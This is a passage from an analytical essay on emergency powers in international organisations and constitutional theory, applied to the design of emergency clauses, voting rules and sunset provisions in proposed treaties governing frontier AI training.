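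Twenty-two European governments had signed vaccine contracts that depended on a pandemic, and the WHO's pandemic declaration directly activated 11 of them. Governments had to buy large stocks of vaccine that they never used. When the WHO finally published the names of the committee's members, many turned out to have close ties to drug companies.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe held an inquiry and published a highly critical report. The WHO's own review committee found no direct evidence that industry had influenced the decisions, but it criticised the WHO's secrecy and its handling of conflicts of interest. The WHO accepted more open procedures, and the Director-General kept the power to declare emergencies.

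Swine flu is only one case, and the next major outbreak doesn't fit the idea of a trap. Guinea confirmed Ebola in March 2014, but the WHO did not declare an emergency until August, and critics accused it of doing too little. The swine flu backlash may have made officials more cautious, though this is hard to prove. If an AI agency stopped a training run that proved harmless, its staff might hesitate the next time.

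### The euro crisis

From 2010, several euro-area governments could no longer borrow at affordable rates. The others lent them money through emergency funds, the last of which became the European Stability Mechanism. In return, the borrowers had to accept reforms drawn up with the "Troika" of the European Commission, the ECB and the International Monetary Fund, including changes to wages, employment law and public health care. From 2015, Greece also needed the Troika's agreement before passing relevant economic laws. An Irish member of parliament challenged the Mechanism, but the EU's highest court upheld it in 2012, while the crisis was still under way.

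Kreuder-Sonnen's March 2019 article lists the Troika's hold over Greek legislation among the powers that persisted, but that control was temporary. The loan programme that contained the condition had ended in August 2018, and a period of closer EU monitoring ended in August 2022. The fund still exists and can attach conditions to loans, so similar control could be imposed again, just as the SARS travel warnings could be repeated after they ended.

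The ECB's new role lasted longer. The EU treaties prohibit it from lending to governments or buying bonds directly from them. In May 2010 it began buying government bonds from investors, and in 2012 its president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro. The ECB then announced a larger programme for countries that accepted reforms, but never used it because the announcement calmed the markets. Kreuder-Sonnen reports that most euro-area governments, including Germany's, supported the ECB's interventions, although the German central bank opposed them.

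When Covid-19 arrived in March 2020, the ECB started another programme, this time without requiring reforms in return, and eventually expanded it to €1.85 trillion. Two months after the programme started, Germany's constitutional court ruled that the ECB had exceeded its powers in an earlier programme by failing to show that it had weighed the economic side effects. The ECB supplied more explanation, the German parliament accepted it within about two months, and the purchases continued.

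### Why some powers were restricted

Kreuder-Sonnen argues that what happened to each power depended on a dispute over whether it was proportionate. Supporters tend to win if people still take the crisis seriously and the measure seems to have worked. Opponents do better once the danger has faded, and better still if the measure violates individual rights. SARS and swine flu fit this explanation well, since the WHO claimed similar authority in both but only SARS turned out to be as dangerous as people had feared.

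The Security Council cases are his best evidence against the simpler theory that powerful states keep whatever powers they like. The same states wanted to keep both the lawmaking and the blacklists, and only the blacklists were restricted. But the two cases also differed in other ways. Fear of terrorism was stronger in 2004, during the main dispute over lawmaking, than in the later years of the dispute over blacklists. The blacklists also harmed identifiable people, who could go to court.

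The euro bailouts don't fit the theory well. They cut people's wages and social protection and provoked widespread resistance, yet the lending system became permanent. Kreuder-Sonnen attributes this to the creditors' institutional power as well as their arguments. His article also attributes the survival of Council lawmaking mainly to the permanent members' power, whereas the book gives more weight to persuasion. The theory is reasonable but only weakly tested, because there are six cases and at least four plausible causes (fear, results, individual rights and state power).

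Voting rules probably also help emergency measures last. A permanent member of the Security Council can veto the repeal of a resolution it likes, and changing the EU treaties requires every member state to agree. Unanimity therefore makes emergency exceptions attractive and also makes whatever they create hard to undo.

### Covid-19 and the use of end dates

The WHO did not need new emergency powers for Covid-19 because it could already declare an emergency, which it did on 30 January 2020. It had much less influence over what governments did next, and many restricted travel despite its advice against travel and trade restrictions. In an essay in Heupel and colleagues' collection, Kreuder-Sonnen and Jonathan White, a political theorist at the London School of Economics, cite the first months of the pandemic as a crisis that weakened international bodies.

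At least two of the emergency measures that the EU adopted with fixed end dates in these years did end. A scheme that lent about €98 billion to help governments protect jobs expired at the end of 2022, as planned. That December, the EU also adopted a one-year cap on gas prices, which it extended once and let lapse in January 2025. Both relied on Article 122, the treaty article also used to freeze Russia's reserves with no end date. This suggests that a sunset clause can work if it is in the text from the start and continuing the measure takes a new vote. But these measures were easier to end because the crisis had eased and governments had no strong reason to keep them. The Council of the European Union also kept its power to act under Article 122.

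### Useful adaptation or government by emergency

What Kreuder-Sonnen calls normalization may sometimes just be reform. Vabulas suggests that an emergency power may last because the old procedures were inadequate, and notes that the public often wants international bodies to do more in a crisis. The SARS case supports her view, since the old health regulations dealt badly with new diseases and member states openly approved replacement regulations two years after the outbreak. Kreuder-Sonnen agrees that the WHO's intervention saved lives, but he remains sceptical overall of emergency powers that aren't governed by rules set in advance, partly because powerful states can use them for their own ends.

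In his 2019 book *Politics of Last Resort*, White accepts that the dangers leaders cite can be real. But he argues that in the euro crisis, leaders presented their policies as forced on them by events when they had chosen to put financial stability first, which mostly benefited private investors. They made the main decisions in negotiations among governments and officials, where voters had little influence. An AI council facing a dangerous new training method could do the same. It might lower the compute limit for everyone, pause one company or restrict research. Each option would hurt different people, and calling one a technical necessity would hide the choice among them.

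Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, another contributor to the collection, doubts that leaders in the euro crisis ignored their voters. In a survey from early 2012, 61 per cent of Germans opposed bailout payments to indebted EU countries and 28 per cent supported them, so the German government had good electoral reasons to insist on harsh terms. He thinks the problem was that each government answered only to its own citizens. Kreuder-Sonnen and White reply that following opinion polls does not replace open debate, and that Greece was in effect under emergency rule by the Troika and Germany.

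Both points apply to the November 2025 draft treaty. If the US and Chinese governments approved an emergency limit on AI training, they might be following public opinion at home (to the extent that Chinese citizens can express a view), but the limit would also bind people in the other member countries.

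## Arguments from constitutional theory

Political theorists have argued for centuries about whether a government may set aside its own rules in an emergency. Their arguments give fairly good support to temporary emergency measures in an AI treaty, but little to emergency amendments. Most also assume a single state with courts, police and an electorate, and some fail without these.

### Acting against the law for the public good

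The classic defence of emergency power comes from John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke argues that lawmakers cannot foresee every danger, and that a legislature is often out of session or too large to act quickly. Applying a law rigidly can also do harm, as when the only way to stop a spreading fire is to pull down an innocent man's house. Since government exists to preserve its people as far as possible, Locke concludes that the executive has a power, which he calls prerogative, to act for the public good where the law is silent and sometimes against the law.

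Locke thinks the people can usually tell from the results whether a ruler has used prerogative well, and that they rarely object while the ruler is acting in their interest. But if the legislature can meet only when the executive summons it, and the two disagree, there is "no judge on earth" between them. The people can then only "appeal to heaven", which in practice means revolt. Locke considers this safe enough because he thinks people won't revolt until most of them feel the harm.

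Locke raises the best objection to his own argument. He repeats an old saying that the reigns of good princes are the most dangerous to liberty, because their successors treat those princes' actions as precedents. The World Health Organization's move from unauthorised SARS warnings to its swine flu declaration is a mild example.

### The Roman dictatorship

In *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*, a chapter of his *Discourses on Livy* (1531), Niccolò Machiavelli argues that a republic should set up a lawful emergency procedure in advance. Like Locke, he begins with the problem of delay. A republic's councils and magistrates cannot act alone, and getting them to agree can take longer than a danger allows. A republic with no lawful way to act fast must then either keep its rules and be ruined or break them to survive. Breaking them may work on that occasion,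 but once people are used to seeing rules broken for good reasons, others can use the same pretext to break them for bad ones.

Rome's emergency procedure was the dictatorship. The consuls, the two chief magistrates, appointed one man for at most six months to deal with a particular danger. He could decide without consulting anyone and punish without appeal, but he could not take authority away from the Senate or the people, abolish old institutions or create new ones.

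Machiavelli also liked that the consuls appointed the dictator themselves, even though they then had to obey him, because people resent a loss of power less when they choose it. An AI treaty could copy this by having the United States and China, whose companies have the most to lose, declare the emergency together. However, either country could then block the declaration.

The weak point in Machiavelli's argument is his claim that no lawfully appointed dictator ever harmed Rome. Caesar was a dictator too, but Machiavelli blames the harm such men did on how long they held command, and says they would have taken another title if this one hadn't existed. He may be right, but his claim is almost impossible to disprove if any dictator who did harm is counted as having escaped the rules.

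Machiavelli's modern example is also awkward. He praises Venice for letting a few citizens decide urgent matters without wider consultation, provided they all agree. He probably had in mind the Council of Ten, which began in 1310 as an extraordinary response to a revolt and became a regular institution in 1355.

The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter adapted the Roman model to modern democracies in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948). The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus, in *The Constitution of Law*, sets out Rossiter's three premises before criticising them. The first is that democratic government suits peacetime and often cannot cope with a grave crisis. The second is that it must therefore change temporarily, by as much as the crisis requires. The third is that the altered government's only purpose must be to save the state, its constitution and its people's liberties.

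Rossiter concluded that a democracy could use dictatorship and remain constitutional if it met eleven criteria. Under these criteria, the people who will hold the power should never decide when it begins or ends, and no measure should be permanent "in character or effect". Officials must answer afterwards for what they did, and the government should return as completely as possible to its earlier condition.

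The two draft AI treaties do badly by these standards, because the Director-General both declares the emergency and acts on it, and a change has no end date once the Council approves it.

Abraham Lincoln, whom Rossiter considered the greatest of constitutional dictators, did not meet Rossiter's own criteria for constitutional dictatorship. Lincoln gave himself emergency powers in the Civil War and suspended the right to challenge detention in court before Congress had authorised it. Rossiter explained that Lincoln had no alternative. Dyzenhaus replies that a dictator who can plead necessity can set aside the emergency rules along with the ordinary ones, so the criteria amount to a hope that he will act in good faith.

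### Suspending a rule and changing it

The limits on the Roman dictator illustrate the difference between suspending a rule and changing it, which are easy to confuse in an emergency clause. A suspended rule applies again after a time without anyone having to restore it, while a changed rule stays changed until somebody changes it back. The dictator could override a citizen's right of appeal during the danger, but he could not abolish the right.

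The difference between a temporary measure and an amendment determines who has to win the next vote. Suppose the five-state treaty caps training at 10^24 FLOP, and the parties lower the cap to 10^23 in an emergency. A ninety-day measure would expire unless A, B and C found the votes to renew it. An amendment that binds everyone would stay in force until E found the votes to undo it, by the same slow procedure that made an emergency route attractive, so a mistake made in an emergency could last for years.

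Some constitutions forbid amendment during a state of emergency because the amendment rule protects everything else in the constitution, and people are most willing to relax it in an emergency. Fear makes a large majority easier to assemble, and the government's emergency powers may affect who is free to object.

*Emergencies and the Rule of Law in a Time of COVID* (Dyzenhaus, 2020) includes the worst example of emergency amendment, Germany's Enabling Act of 1933. The day after fire gutted the parliament building in February, the president suspended civil liberties by decree, and the police began arresting Communist members of parliament. In March, parliament passed the act by the two-thirds majority required for an amendment, allowing Hitler's cabinet to make laws that departed from the constitution. The act was due to expire after four years, but by then Hitler controlled the parliament,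 which renewed it. A ban on amendment during emergencies would hardly have stopped Hitler, but it would have taken away the act's claim to legality.

The same reasoning is an argument against emergency amendment of an AI treaty, but its strength depends on whom an amendment binds. If an amendment binds only the states that accept it, a state that rejects it doesn't need a ban on emergency amendments for protection. A ban could even do harm by preventing willing states from agreeing to a lower cap among themselves. There is little need for a ban in the September 2025 draft, which has a unanimity rule, and a greater need in the November 2025 draft, which two governments can amend for everybody.

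A narrower ban would probably be enough. It could protect the amendment procedure, the Council's voting rules, the right to withdraw and the emergency clause itself while any emergency measure was in force. The Council could still lower a training limit for ninety days or pause a class of training runs. If the lower limit proved worth keeping, the parties could adopt it permanently by the ordinary procedure.

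Temporary measures can have permanent effects. An order to delete a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) might expire after thirty days, but the model would still be gone. Such an order would fail Rossiter's test, which requires a measure's effects to be temporary as well as the measure itself. An emergency clause could allow orders to pause a training run or seal a data centre, but leave deletion to a slower procedure, at least where sealing is enough to contain the danger.

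### Whether law can control the exception

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, thought that limits like these could not hold. His *Political Theology* (1922) opens with the claim that the sovereign is whoever "decides on the exception". In his view, legal rules presuppose normal conditions, and no rule can describe in advance every threat to a state or the right response. Someone therefore has to decide whether an emergency exists and what to do about it, and the law cannot control that decision. Schmitt thought courts and parliaments could not act decisively enough, so the decision fell to the executive.

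Even if a rule cannot define every emergency, it can settle who declares one, how long the declaration lasts and who may review it. For example, Bruce Ackerman, an American constitutional lawyer, has proposed requiring a larger legislative majority each time an emergency is extended. A determined leader could ignore such a rule, but the same is true of ordinary law, so this possibility doesn't show that law cannot govern emergencies.

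Schmitt's account is stronger as a description of what courts do. Dyzenhaus, who wants to refute him, accepts that the judicial record largely supports him. In *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1942), Britain's highest court considered a wartime regulation that allowed a minister to detain anyone he had "reasonable cause to believe" was hostile. The majority held that the minister's own word was enough.

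### Trusting the executive

Two American law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, think the judges have been right to hold back. Normally, as Posner (2013) explains in *Deference to the Executive*, the executive cannot imprison drug dealers until the legislature has outlawed the drug and a court has approved the punishment. In their view, decisive action becomes more valuable in an emergency, while judges still have less information than the government. Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, therefore reject the "strict" view that constitutional rules apply with full force in a crisis. In a later book they argue that judges should defer whenever the government has any rational basis for what it does.

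Critics of Posner and Vermeule say judges overlook lasting damage to institutions and bad policy made out of fear. Posner and Vermeule think neither is a good enough reason for courts to intervene more. They are defending the judges' general practice, so one bad decision does not refute them.

But governments do seem to err towards restricting too much in emergencies. *Chaos and Rules* (Gross 2003) quotes a 1987 speech by US Supreme Court justice William Brennan, who said that after each perceived security crisis the United States had realised with remorse that its restrictions on civil liberties were unnecessary, and had then repeated the error in the next crisis. The best-known case is *Korematsu* (1944), in which the Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast on the army's word that they might be dangerous. The worry that emergency powers do lasting damage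 also looks stronger for international bodies, since none of the six emergency powers that Kreuder-Sonnen studied disappeared altogether.

Stephen Holmes, another American law professor, disputes the premise that an executive does better without rules. He argues that rules are most useful in a crisis, when people are under pressure and likely to make mistakes. Emergency-room staff follow protocols for this reason. His argument supports settling an AI agency's crisis procedures in advance, though a protocol would help less with a kind of failure nobody had foreseen.

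Some critics would keep deference but attach conditions. *Manufactured Emergencies*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal's online forum, recommends that courts stop deferring when they have reason to believe that officials are lying about an emergency or grossly exaggerating it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein would have judges require clear authorisation from the legislature for any emergency restriction on liberty, and some kind of hearing for the people affected. He points out that on the same day it decided *Korematsu*, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not keep detaining a Japanese American woman whose loyalty it had accepted, because Congress had not authorised her detention.

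Sunstein's rule would be useful in an AI treaty. A council with a duty to "monitor compliance" could not claim a power to shut down data centres unless the text clearly gave it one. Dyzenhaus thinks the rule is too weak in practice, because judges have accepted vague statutes as clear authority. *Korematsu* is an example, since one dissenting judge found no act of Congress authorising the removal.

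### Breaking the law openly or staying under it

Gross agrees with Schmitt that governments will break the rules in a grave emergency, but he wants to keep those violations from damaging the rules. His premises are that emergencies call for extraordinary responses, that constitutional arguments have rarely held governments back, and that emergency measures tend to seep into ordinary law. As evidence for the last premise, he cites a 1970s US Senate committee that found nearly 470 pieces of emergency legislation still in force after four decades of almost continuous emergency.

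Gross concludes that officials may sometimes act illegally, provided they admit it. In his example, the police hold a suspect who has planted a bomb and will not say where. Gross would keep the legal ban on torture absolute, because a written exception would contaminate the law. If the police torture the suspect anyway, they must acknowledge it. The public then decides whether to punish them or to ratify the act, for instance through an immunity law. Officials cannot be sure of the outcome, which gives them a reason to hold back. Gross thinks Locke's theory lacks this public decision, because it treats any illegal act that serves the public good as legitimate from the start.

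*Models of extra-legality* (Gross and Ní Aoláin, 2009) distinguishes Gross's proposal from the political realists' view that a state in danger can disregard legal niceties. Gross wants the breach to still count as a violation, so that the rule survives it.

Dyzenhaus objects that officials will soon expect immunity and will usually get it. If so, forgiving illegal acts afterwards differs little from permitting them in advance. Machiavelli's warning also applies, since a public that repeatedly ratifies lawbreaking may get used to it.

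Dyzenhaus argues that emergency action must remain under law, and that a statute merely authorising it is not enough. He distinguishes between legal "black holes", where the law does not constrain the government, and "grey holes", where people have some procedural rights but too few to challenge the government effectively. He considers grey holes worse because they make unchecked power look lawful. He therefore argues that governments should act under legislation that lets judges examine the substance of their decisions, and that judges should admit it if they cannot do this in a crisis.

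Dyzenhaus draws part of his evidence from apartheid South Africa. A 1963 law let the police hold people for interrogation for up to 90 days, and the power lapsed after a year unless the president renewed it by proclamation. A sunset clause gives little protection if the official who holds the power can renew it. In 1964 the country's highest court refused to give the detained activist Albie Sachs reading and writing materials, because it concluded that the legislature had intended detention to put psychological pressure on detainees. According to Dyzenhaus, the ruling encouraged the security forces to believe that they could torture detainees with impunity. Later laws allowed indefinite detention.

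The November 2025 draft's review of unilateral action against AI projects is close to a grey hole, because either the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

The main difficulty for Dyzenhaus is that he relies on judges to do what they have often failed to do. They have sometimes done better, as in 2004, when Britain's highest court ruled against a law that allowed indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects but not British ones. All but one of the judges in the majority accepted the government's claim of an emergency. They objected mainly to the discrimination, which they could assess without secret intelligence. A court could similarly strike down an order that stopped a Chinese laboratory's training run but allowed an identical American one, without deciding how dangerous either model was.

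### From states to treaties

Locke's argument from delay is stronger for an AI treaty, because he was worried about one slow legislature and an amendment to the treaty may have to pass through dozens. But his premise that the people permit their ruler to act for them does not apply between states. In his example, a ruler who pulls down a house to stop a fire governs both the owner and the neighbours. If state A shuts down a data centre in state E, the people of E cannot vote A's government out.

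Other governments are the nearest substitute for an electorate. Westbrook (2019), in *Legality and Morality in International Law*, applies Gross's model to two sets of air strikes on Syria, by the United States in April 2017 and by the United States, Britain and France a year later. Both followed reported chemical attacks on civilians. Most international lawyers considered the strikes unlawful because Syria had not consented, the Security Council had not authorised them and they were not self-defence. Yet ten states endorsed the 2017 strike in the Security Council the next day, and only three condemned it as unlawful. About 35 states, including two of the attackers, politically supported the 2018 strikes, while 12 called them unlawful. Westbrook interprets the support as a judgment that the strikes were illegal but legitimate.

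The Syrian case doesn't fit Gross's model very well, because under the model officials must admit that they broke the law, and Britain insisted that the 2018 strikes were lawful. Many of the supporters were American allies, and Russia, China and Iran were among the critics, so governments may have been judging the attackers more than the act. Disapproval would also have had little effect on the attackers, since all three have vetoes in the Security Council. A small state that broke an AI treaty to stop a dangerous training run could expect harsher treatment.

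Of the constitutional arguments, Posner and Vermeule's case for deferring to the executive in emergencies weakens most when applied to an international AI agency. The agency would lack the executive's usual advantages because it would depend on developers for much of its information and on governments to carry out its orders. If it ordered a halt and a member government refused, a court in that country that deferred to the executive would side with the government against the emergency measure.

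Carl Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. A treaty can name the Director-General as the person who declares an emergency, but each government still decides whether to obey. By Schmitt's definition, the member states would remain sovereign, so his theory gives an AI council no basis for claiming unlimited power.

Dyzenhaus's position relies on courts, but few can review disputes between states. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and many have not done so in advance. Yet legality becomes more important, because a council without police depends on governments choosing to comply. The Soviet Union and France refused to pay for peacekeeping that they thought the UN General Assembly had no power to order. A clear emergency clause would prevent E from using that excuse. E might still disobey,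 as Hungary did when it ignored a lawful EU decision to relocate asylum seekers, but it would be even less likely to obey an order with no clear legal basis.

A council without police is also less dangerous than a Roman dictator because it has no army to keep it in power, although its members may have armies. Machiavelli thought that those who have force can easily acquire a title, but that a title does not create force. The November draft would let the two strongest states act under the agency's title. Brazil or Kenya might receive an emergency order from the agency that was really an American and Chinese demand, one that neither power would have liked to make in its own name. Since such states would have no vote on the Council, they would need to secure any limits on its emergency powers before they joined.

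## Consent, vetoes and the cost of delay

A state that ratifies an emergency clause consents to the orders made under it, so the clause is consistent with the rule that treaties bind only states that agree to them. But if the clause was vague, a government that receives a burdensome order it never expected may not obey. Economic models of voting help explain why vetoes make agreement harder to reach in large groups, and why states still want a veto when they have a lot to lose. The models don't show which of these considerations matters more for frontier AI.

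### Consent given in advance

There is no world legislature, so a treaty, much like a contract, binds the parties because they agreed to it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties calls free consent a universally recognised principle. The principle protects weak states, because a powerful neighbour can't impose duties on them just by collecting enough votes. It is also practical, because nobody can force most governments to carry out a treaty, so they are likely to ignore a duty they never accepted.

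Governments are protective of the principle of consent. The UN Secretariat once suggested that some treaties could enter into force automatically for every state that neither voted against them nor opted out. Helfer notes in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* that states objected loudly. Yet governments accept amendments to the ship-safety convention by staying silent, because they agreed to its procedure for changing technical rules when they ratified it.

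A state that ratifies an emergency clause agrees to accept orders from the treaty's council without knowing which training runs they will stop. People accept this kind of uncertainty whenever they sign a contract that sends disputes to an arbitrator. Some treaty conferences can already decide by majority, and *Collective Decision Making in International Governance* describes them as essentially "international legislatures".

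It is less clear how much E must be able to foresee, and no international court is known to have set a general test. YIP Institute's *The Illusion of Consent in International Law* argues that very broad advance consent is hardly consent at all, and gives Sudan as an example. By joining the UN in 1956, Sudan agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions. In 2005 the Council referred the conflict in Darfur to the International Criminal Court, which had begun work only in 2002 and whose jurisdiction Sudan had rejected.

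The argument that the Security Council can bind states only in ways they foresaw when they joined the UN is legally weak, because it would prevent the Council from ever responding to a new kind of threat. In 2019, the International Criminal Court's appeals judges held that the Council's resolution on Darfur obliged Sudan to cooperate with the court. Sudan's broad consent on joining the UN was enough to create that duty, but it did little to make Sudan comply, and the government had spent the previous decade refusing to hand over its president, Omar al-Bashir.

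States sometimes leave a treaty when it comes to require more than they thought they had accepted. In the late 1990s, three Caribbean countries withdrew from human rights treaties after international bodies interpreted them in a way that effectively abolished the death penalty in those countries. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, cites this among several cases of states leaving treaties to challenge rules they disliked.

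A reasonable standard for an AI treaty is that a parliament can tell from the clause, before ratification, who can give orders, what kind, to whom and for how long. A power to "lower the training limit to no less than 10^22 FLOP for ninety days" would pass if the clause also named the council that decides. A power to change the training thresholds, as in the two 2025 drafts, specifies the subject but not how far or in which direction the thresholds could move. A power to "take any measures necessary to avert a risk from AI" specifies almost none of this. If a council used it to close a country's data centres, the government could plausibly object that its parliament had never agreed to that.

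Narrow wording can also become outdated. If dangerous capabilities came to depend mainly on the computing used to run a model, a clause about training would not cover them. Negotiators could reduce this problem by listing several kinds of measure, each with its own limits.

### Choosing a voting rule

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, two American economists, modelled the choice of a voting rule in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they ask which rule a rational person would want for a group before knowing what decisions will come up. The person faces two costs:

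- **The cost of being outvoted**, which is the harm from decisions the person opposes. It is highest if any single member can act for the whole group, and it falls as more members have to agree. Under unanimity it is zero, because the person can block anything harmful.
- **The cost of reaching a decision**, which includes time, effort, bargaining and the value of agreements that never happen. It rises with the number who must agree, and very steeply near unanimity.

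If k of N members must agree, the best rule for a person is the k that minimises E(k) + D(k), where E is the expected cost of being outvoted and D is the expected cost of deciding. At that point, requiring one more member's agreement would raise D by as much as it lowered E. Buchanan and Tullock found nothing special about a simple majority, which is only one possible value of k. In a later chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, they conclude that everyone should want unanimity if reaching decisions cost nothing.

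In an AI emergency, the cost of deciding (D) rises because a dangerous training run continues while governments bargain. The cost of being outvoted (E) also rises, because the powers at stake are far-reaching and an outvoted state might lose an industry or a military advantage. The table uses invented numbers for a treaty with 100 parties, in which urgency triples D and far-reaching powers triple E.

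| Parties that must agree | Cost of deciding | Cost of being outvoted | Total | Total if urgent | Total if urgent and far-reaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| 51 | 4 | 20 | 24 | 32 | 72 |
| 67 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 30 | 54 |
| 90 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 40 | 48 |
| All 100 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 180 | 180 |

In ordinary times, the rule with the lowest total cost in this example requires 90 votes. Urgency alone lowers that to 67, and far-reaching powers bring it back to 90. Unanimity has the highest total cost in each case, but only because the example follows Buchanan and Tullock in assuming that the last few votes are very hard to obtain. Nobody has measured either cost for an AI treaty. Two people could accept the model and still choose opposite rules if one thinks a day's delay could be fatal and the other expects a council to abuse its powers.

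The model suggests that different emergency measures need different majorities. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to insist on near-unanimity before a group can alter established rights. They cite towns where a fifth of nearby property owners can block a change in how someone may use a piece of land. An order to close a lawful data centre resembles such a change. A measure that treats everyone alike is safer for outvoted states because it also binds the states that vote for it. A general cut in the training limit could therefore reasonably need fewer votes than an order against one company.

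A state will also compare these totals with what it would lose without a treaty. If it expected that loss to be 45, it would join under the 51-, 67- or 90-vote rule in the urgent case. In the far-reaching case it would refuse under every rule shown, unless the danger of having no treaty had also grown, which it probably would have. States can therefore stay out because a rule is too loose or too strict.

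The model's weakest assumption here is that nobody knows in advance which side they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock accept that the model has little relevance where people can predict permanent coalitions and one of them starts with a clear advantage. Frontier AI looks a lot like that case. Kenya can be fairly confident that a council won't order it to stop a frontier training run, while the United States can't. The two would therefore prefer different rules, and the model can't be used to choose between them.

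### How often a single objection would block action

Suppose each party independently has a 2 per cent chance of objecting to a necessary measure. The probability that all n parties agree is then 0.98^n, which is about 96 per cent for two parties, 74 per cent for fifteen and 13 per cent for a hundred. For a hundred parties to have a 50 per cent chance of agreeing, each would have to object less than 0.7 per cent of the time.

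Allowing a few objections makes a measure much more likely to pass. With a hundred parties, the chance of success rises from 13 per cent under unanimity to 40 per cent if the rule allows one objection, 68 per cent if it allows two, and about 98 per cent if it allows five. On these assumptions, a treaty could avoid most accidental vetoes while still requiring far more than a simple majority.

But real objections aren't independent, because allies often object together. Suppose the hundred states form five blocs of twenty, and each bloc votes as one and has a 2 per cent chance of objecting. Each state is as likely to object as before, but unanimity now succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, more often than if states objected independently, because the objections fall on the same few occasions. Allowing five objections no longer helps, because an objecting bloc brings twenty. A two-thirds rule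 would still work unless two or more blocs objected at once.

States may also object to measures they have no real problem with. Under unanimity, the others need every member's consent, so any member can demand a large share of the benefit in return for its vote. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's book, explains why a majority rule weakens this tactic. Getting 51 votes out of 100 is easier than getting all 51 members of a smaller group to agree, because in the larger group 49 other members could replace anyone who asks for too much.

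Real objections and bargaining positions can be hard to tell apart, as with Russia's objection to the first list of Novichok agents. Urgency can give a state more to gain from holding out if delay hurts the other states more than it hurts that state.

The state with the dangerous training run is also much more likely to object. If its chance of objecting is 60 per cent, a two-member council that includes it will agree only about 39 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent in the simple calculation. The US-China council in the November draft would therefore be least likely to agree when the dangerous training run belonged to one of its members.

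### Escape clauses and willingness to join

Most research on emergency provisions in treaties is about escape clauses, which let a state temporarily suspend one of its own duties without breaking the treaty. They are common in trade agreements, where a government might need to protect an industry from a sudden rise in imports. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) model two identical countries that promise each other low trade barriers. In every period, domestic companies press each government for protection, and neither government can predict how strong the pressure will be.

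An escape clause lets a government raise its trade barriers for one period, accept a known penalty and then return to the agreement. Without one, a single violation brings permanent retaliation, and this threat works only if both governments care enough about the future to resist even the strongest pressure to break the agreement.

The size of the penalty determines whether the clause works. Suppose a government would rather abandon the agreement than give up more than 10 in any period. If the penalty is 3, the government keeps its promise when breaking it would gain only 2, and pays the penalty when the gain is 6 or 15. If the penalty is 12, it keeps its promise when the gain is 6 but abandons the agreement when the gain is 15. If the penalty is close to zero, it uses the clause all the time and the agreement achieves very little. Nobody has to enforce the penalty, because a government pays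 it to show that it intends to return. The international body only checks and reports the payment.

Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make a treaty easier to conclude, since governments worry less about being stuck with a bad bargain. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, find that governments can be better off if they must wait before using such a clause again.

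Trade practice only partly fits the theory that invoking an escape clause must carry a penalty. Between 1950 and 1994, governments used the main escape clause in the postwar trade agreement, the GATT, 150 times. In principle they owed compensation or faced retaliation, but both had come to play a trivial role, according to research by Krzysztof Pelc that Helfer summarises. Governments instead came to justify using the clause by showing that they met specific conditions, and other members could challenge those claims through the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure. A credible check on whether an emergency is real may therefore partly replace a penalty.

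How well such a check works also depends on the country. Helfer describes a study of states that suspended human rights obligations in emergencies between 1976 and 2007. Stable democracies with strong courts did so most often, and they generally stated which rights they were suspending and for how long. Where courts were weak or voters could not easily remove the government, suspensions often continued for several years with little explanation.

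Provisions that let states out of their duties are very common. Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of treaties on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and had separate groups of coders record the problems each treaty addressed and its design. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009) explains the method. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) reports that 70 per cent of the treaties have withdrawal clauses and 19 per cent have escape clauses. Only 13 treaties, about 6 per cent, have no withdrawal clause, escape clause or limit on duration. Her earlier article *Contracting around International Uncertainty* found that states are more likely to limit a treaty's duration when they are less certain about its future benefits.

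An escape clause lets a state relax one of its own duties, whereas an AI emergency clause would mostly let a council tighten the duties of others. The evidence that escape clauses encourage states to join therefore doesn't carry over. The emergency clause is an added risk for states with frontier developers. It mainly protects other states from those developers, although a lower limit on chip clusters or research could still affect them too. States with frontier developers will probably want a veto over the clause before they join, which helps explain the US-China council.

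States that vote for an emergency halt may pay nothing for it. Buchanan and Tullock describe a town where any resident can have their own street repaired at everyone's expense. The town repairs too many streets, since whoever orders the work pays only a small part of the bill. States without frontier developers could similarly vote for too many halts. A treaty could require every state that votes for a halt to help compensate the developers who have to stop. This would discourage careless votes, but poorer states might be unable to afford to vote for a justified halt.

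An AI treaty could not safely offer an ordinary escape clause to make membership more attractive. Rosendorff and Milner assume that a country can break its promise for a while and then return to cooperation, but a country that exceeded a training limit for ninety days would still have the resulting model afterwards. Some arms-control agreements also lack escape clauses, and Rosendorff and Milner cite the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, as an example.

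Negotiators would need other inducements, such as payments or technical assistance. They could also have the emergency clause expire after perhaps five years unless the parties agreed to keep it. That fits Koremenos's finding about uncertainty and would let states renew their consent as the technology changed. But any party could demand concessions for renewing the clause, and it might lapse just when the parties needed it.

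### Saving time while keeping the veto

Even if powerful states won't give up their vetoes, a treaty can speed up decisions, most obviously by having a small council make them so that fewer governments have to agree. But a two-member council in a hundred-party treaty removes 98 of the 100 vetoes. For the excluded states, this is close to what Buchanan and Tullock call a dictatorship, in which those who expect to hold power see little risk and those who expect to be governed see a lot. A fifteen-member council could represent more of the excluded states, but it would be slower and would reach unanimity less often.

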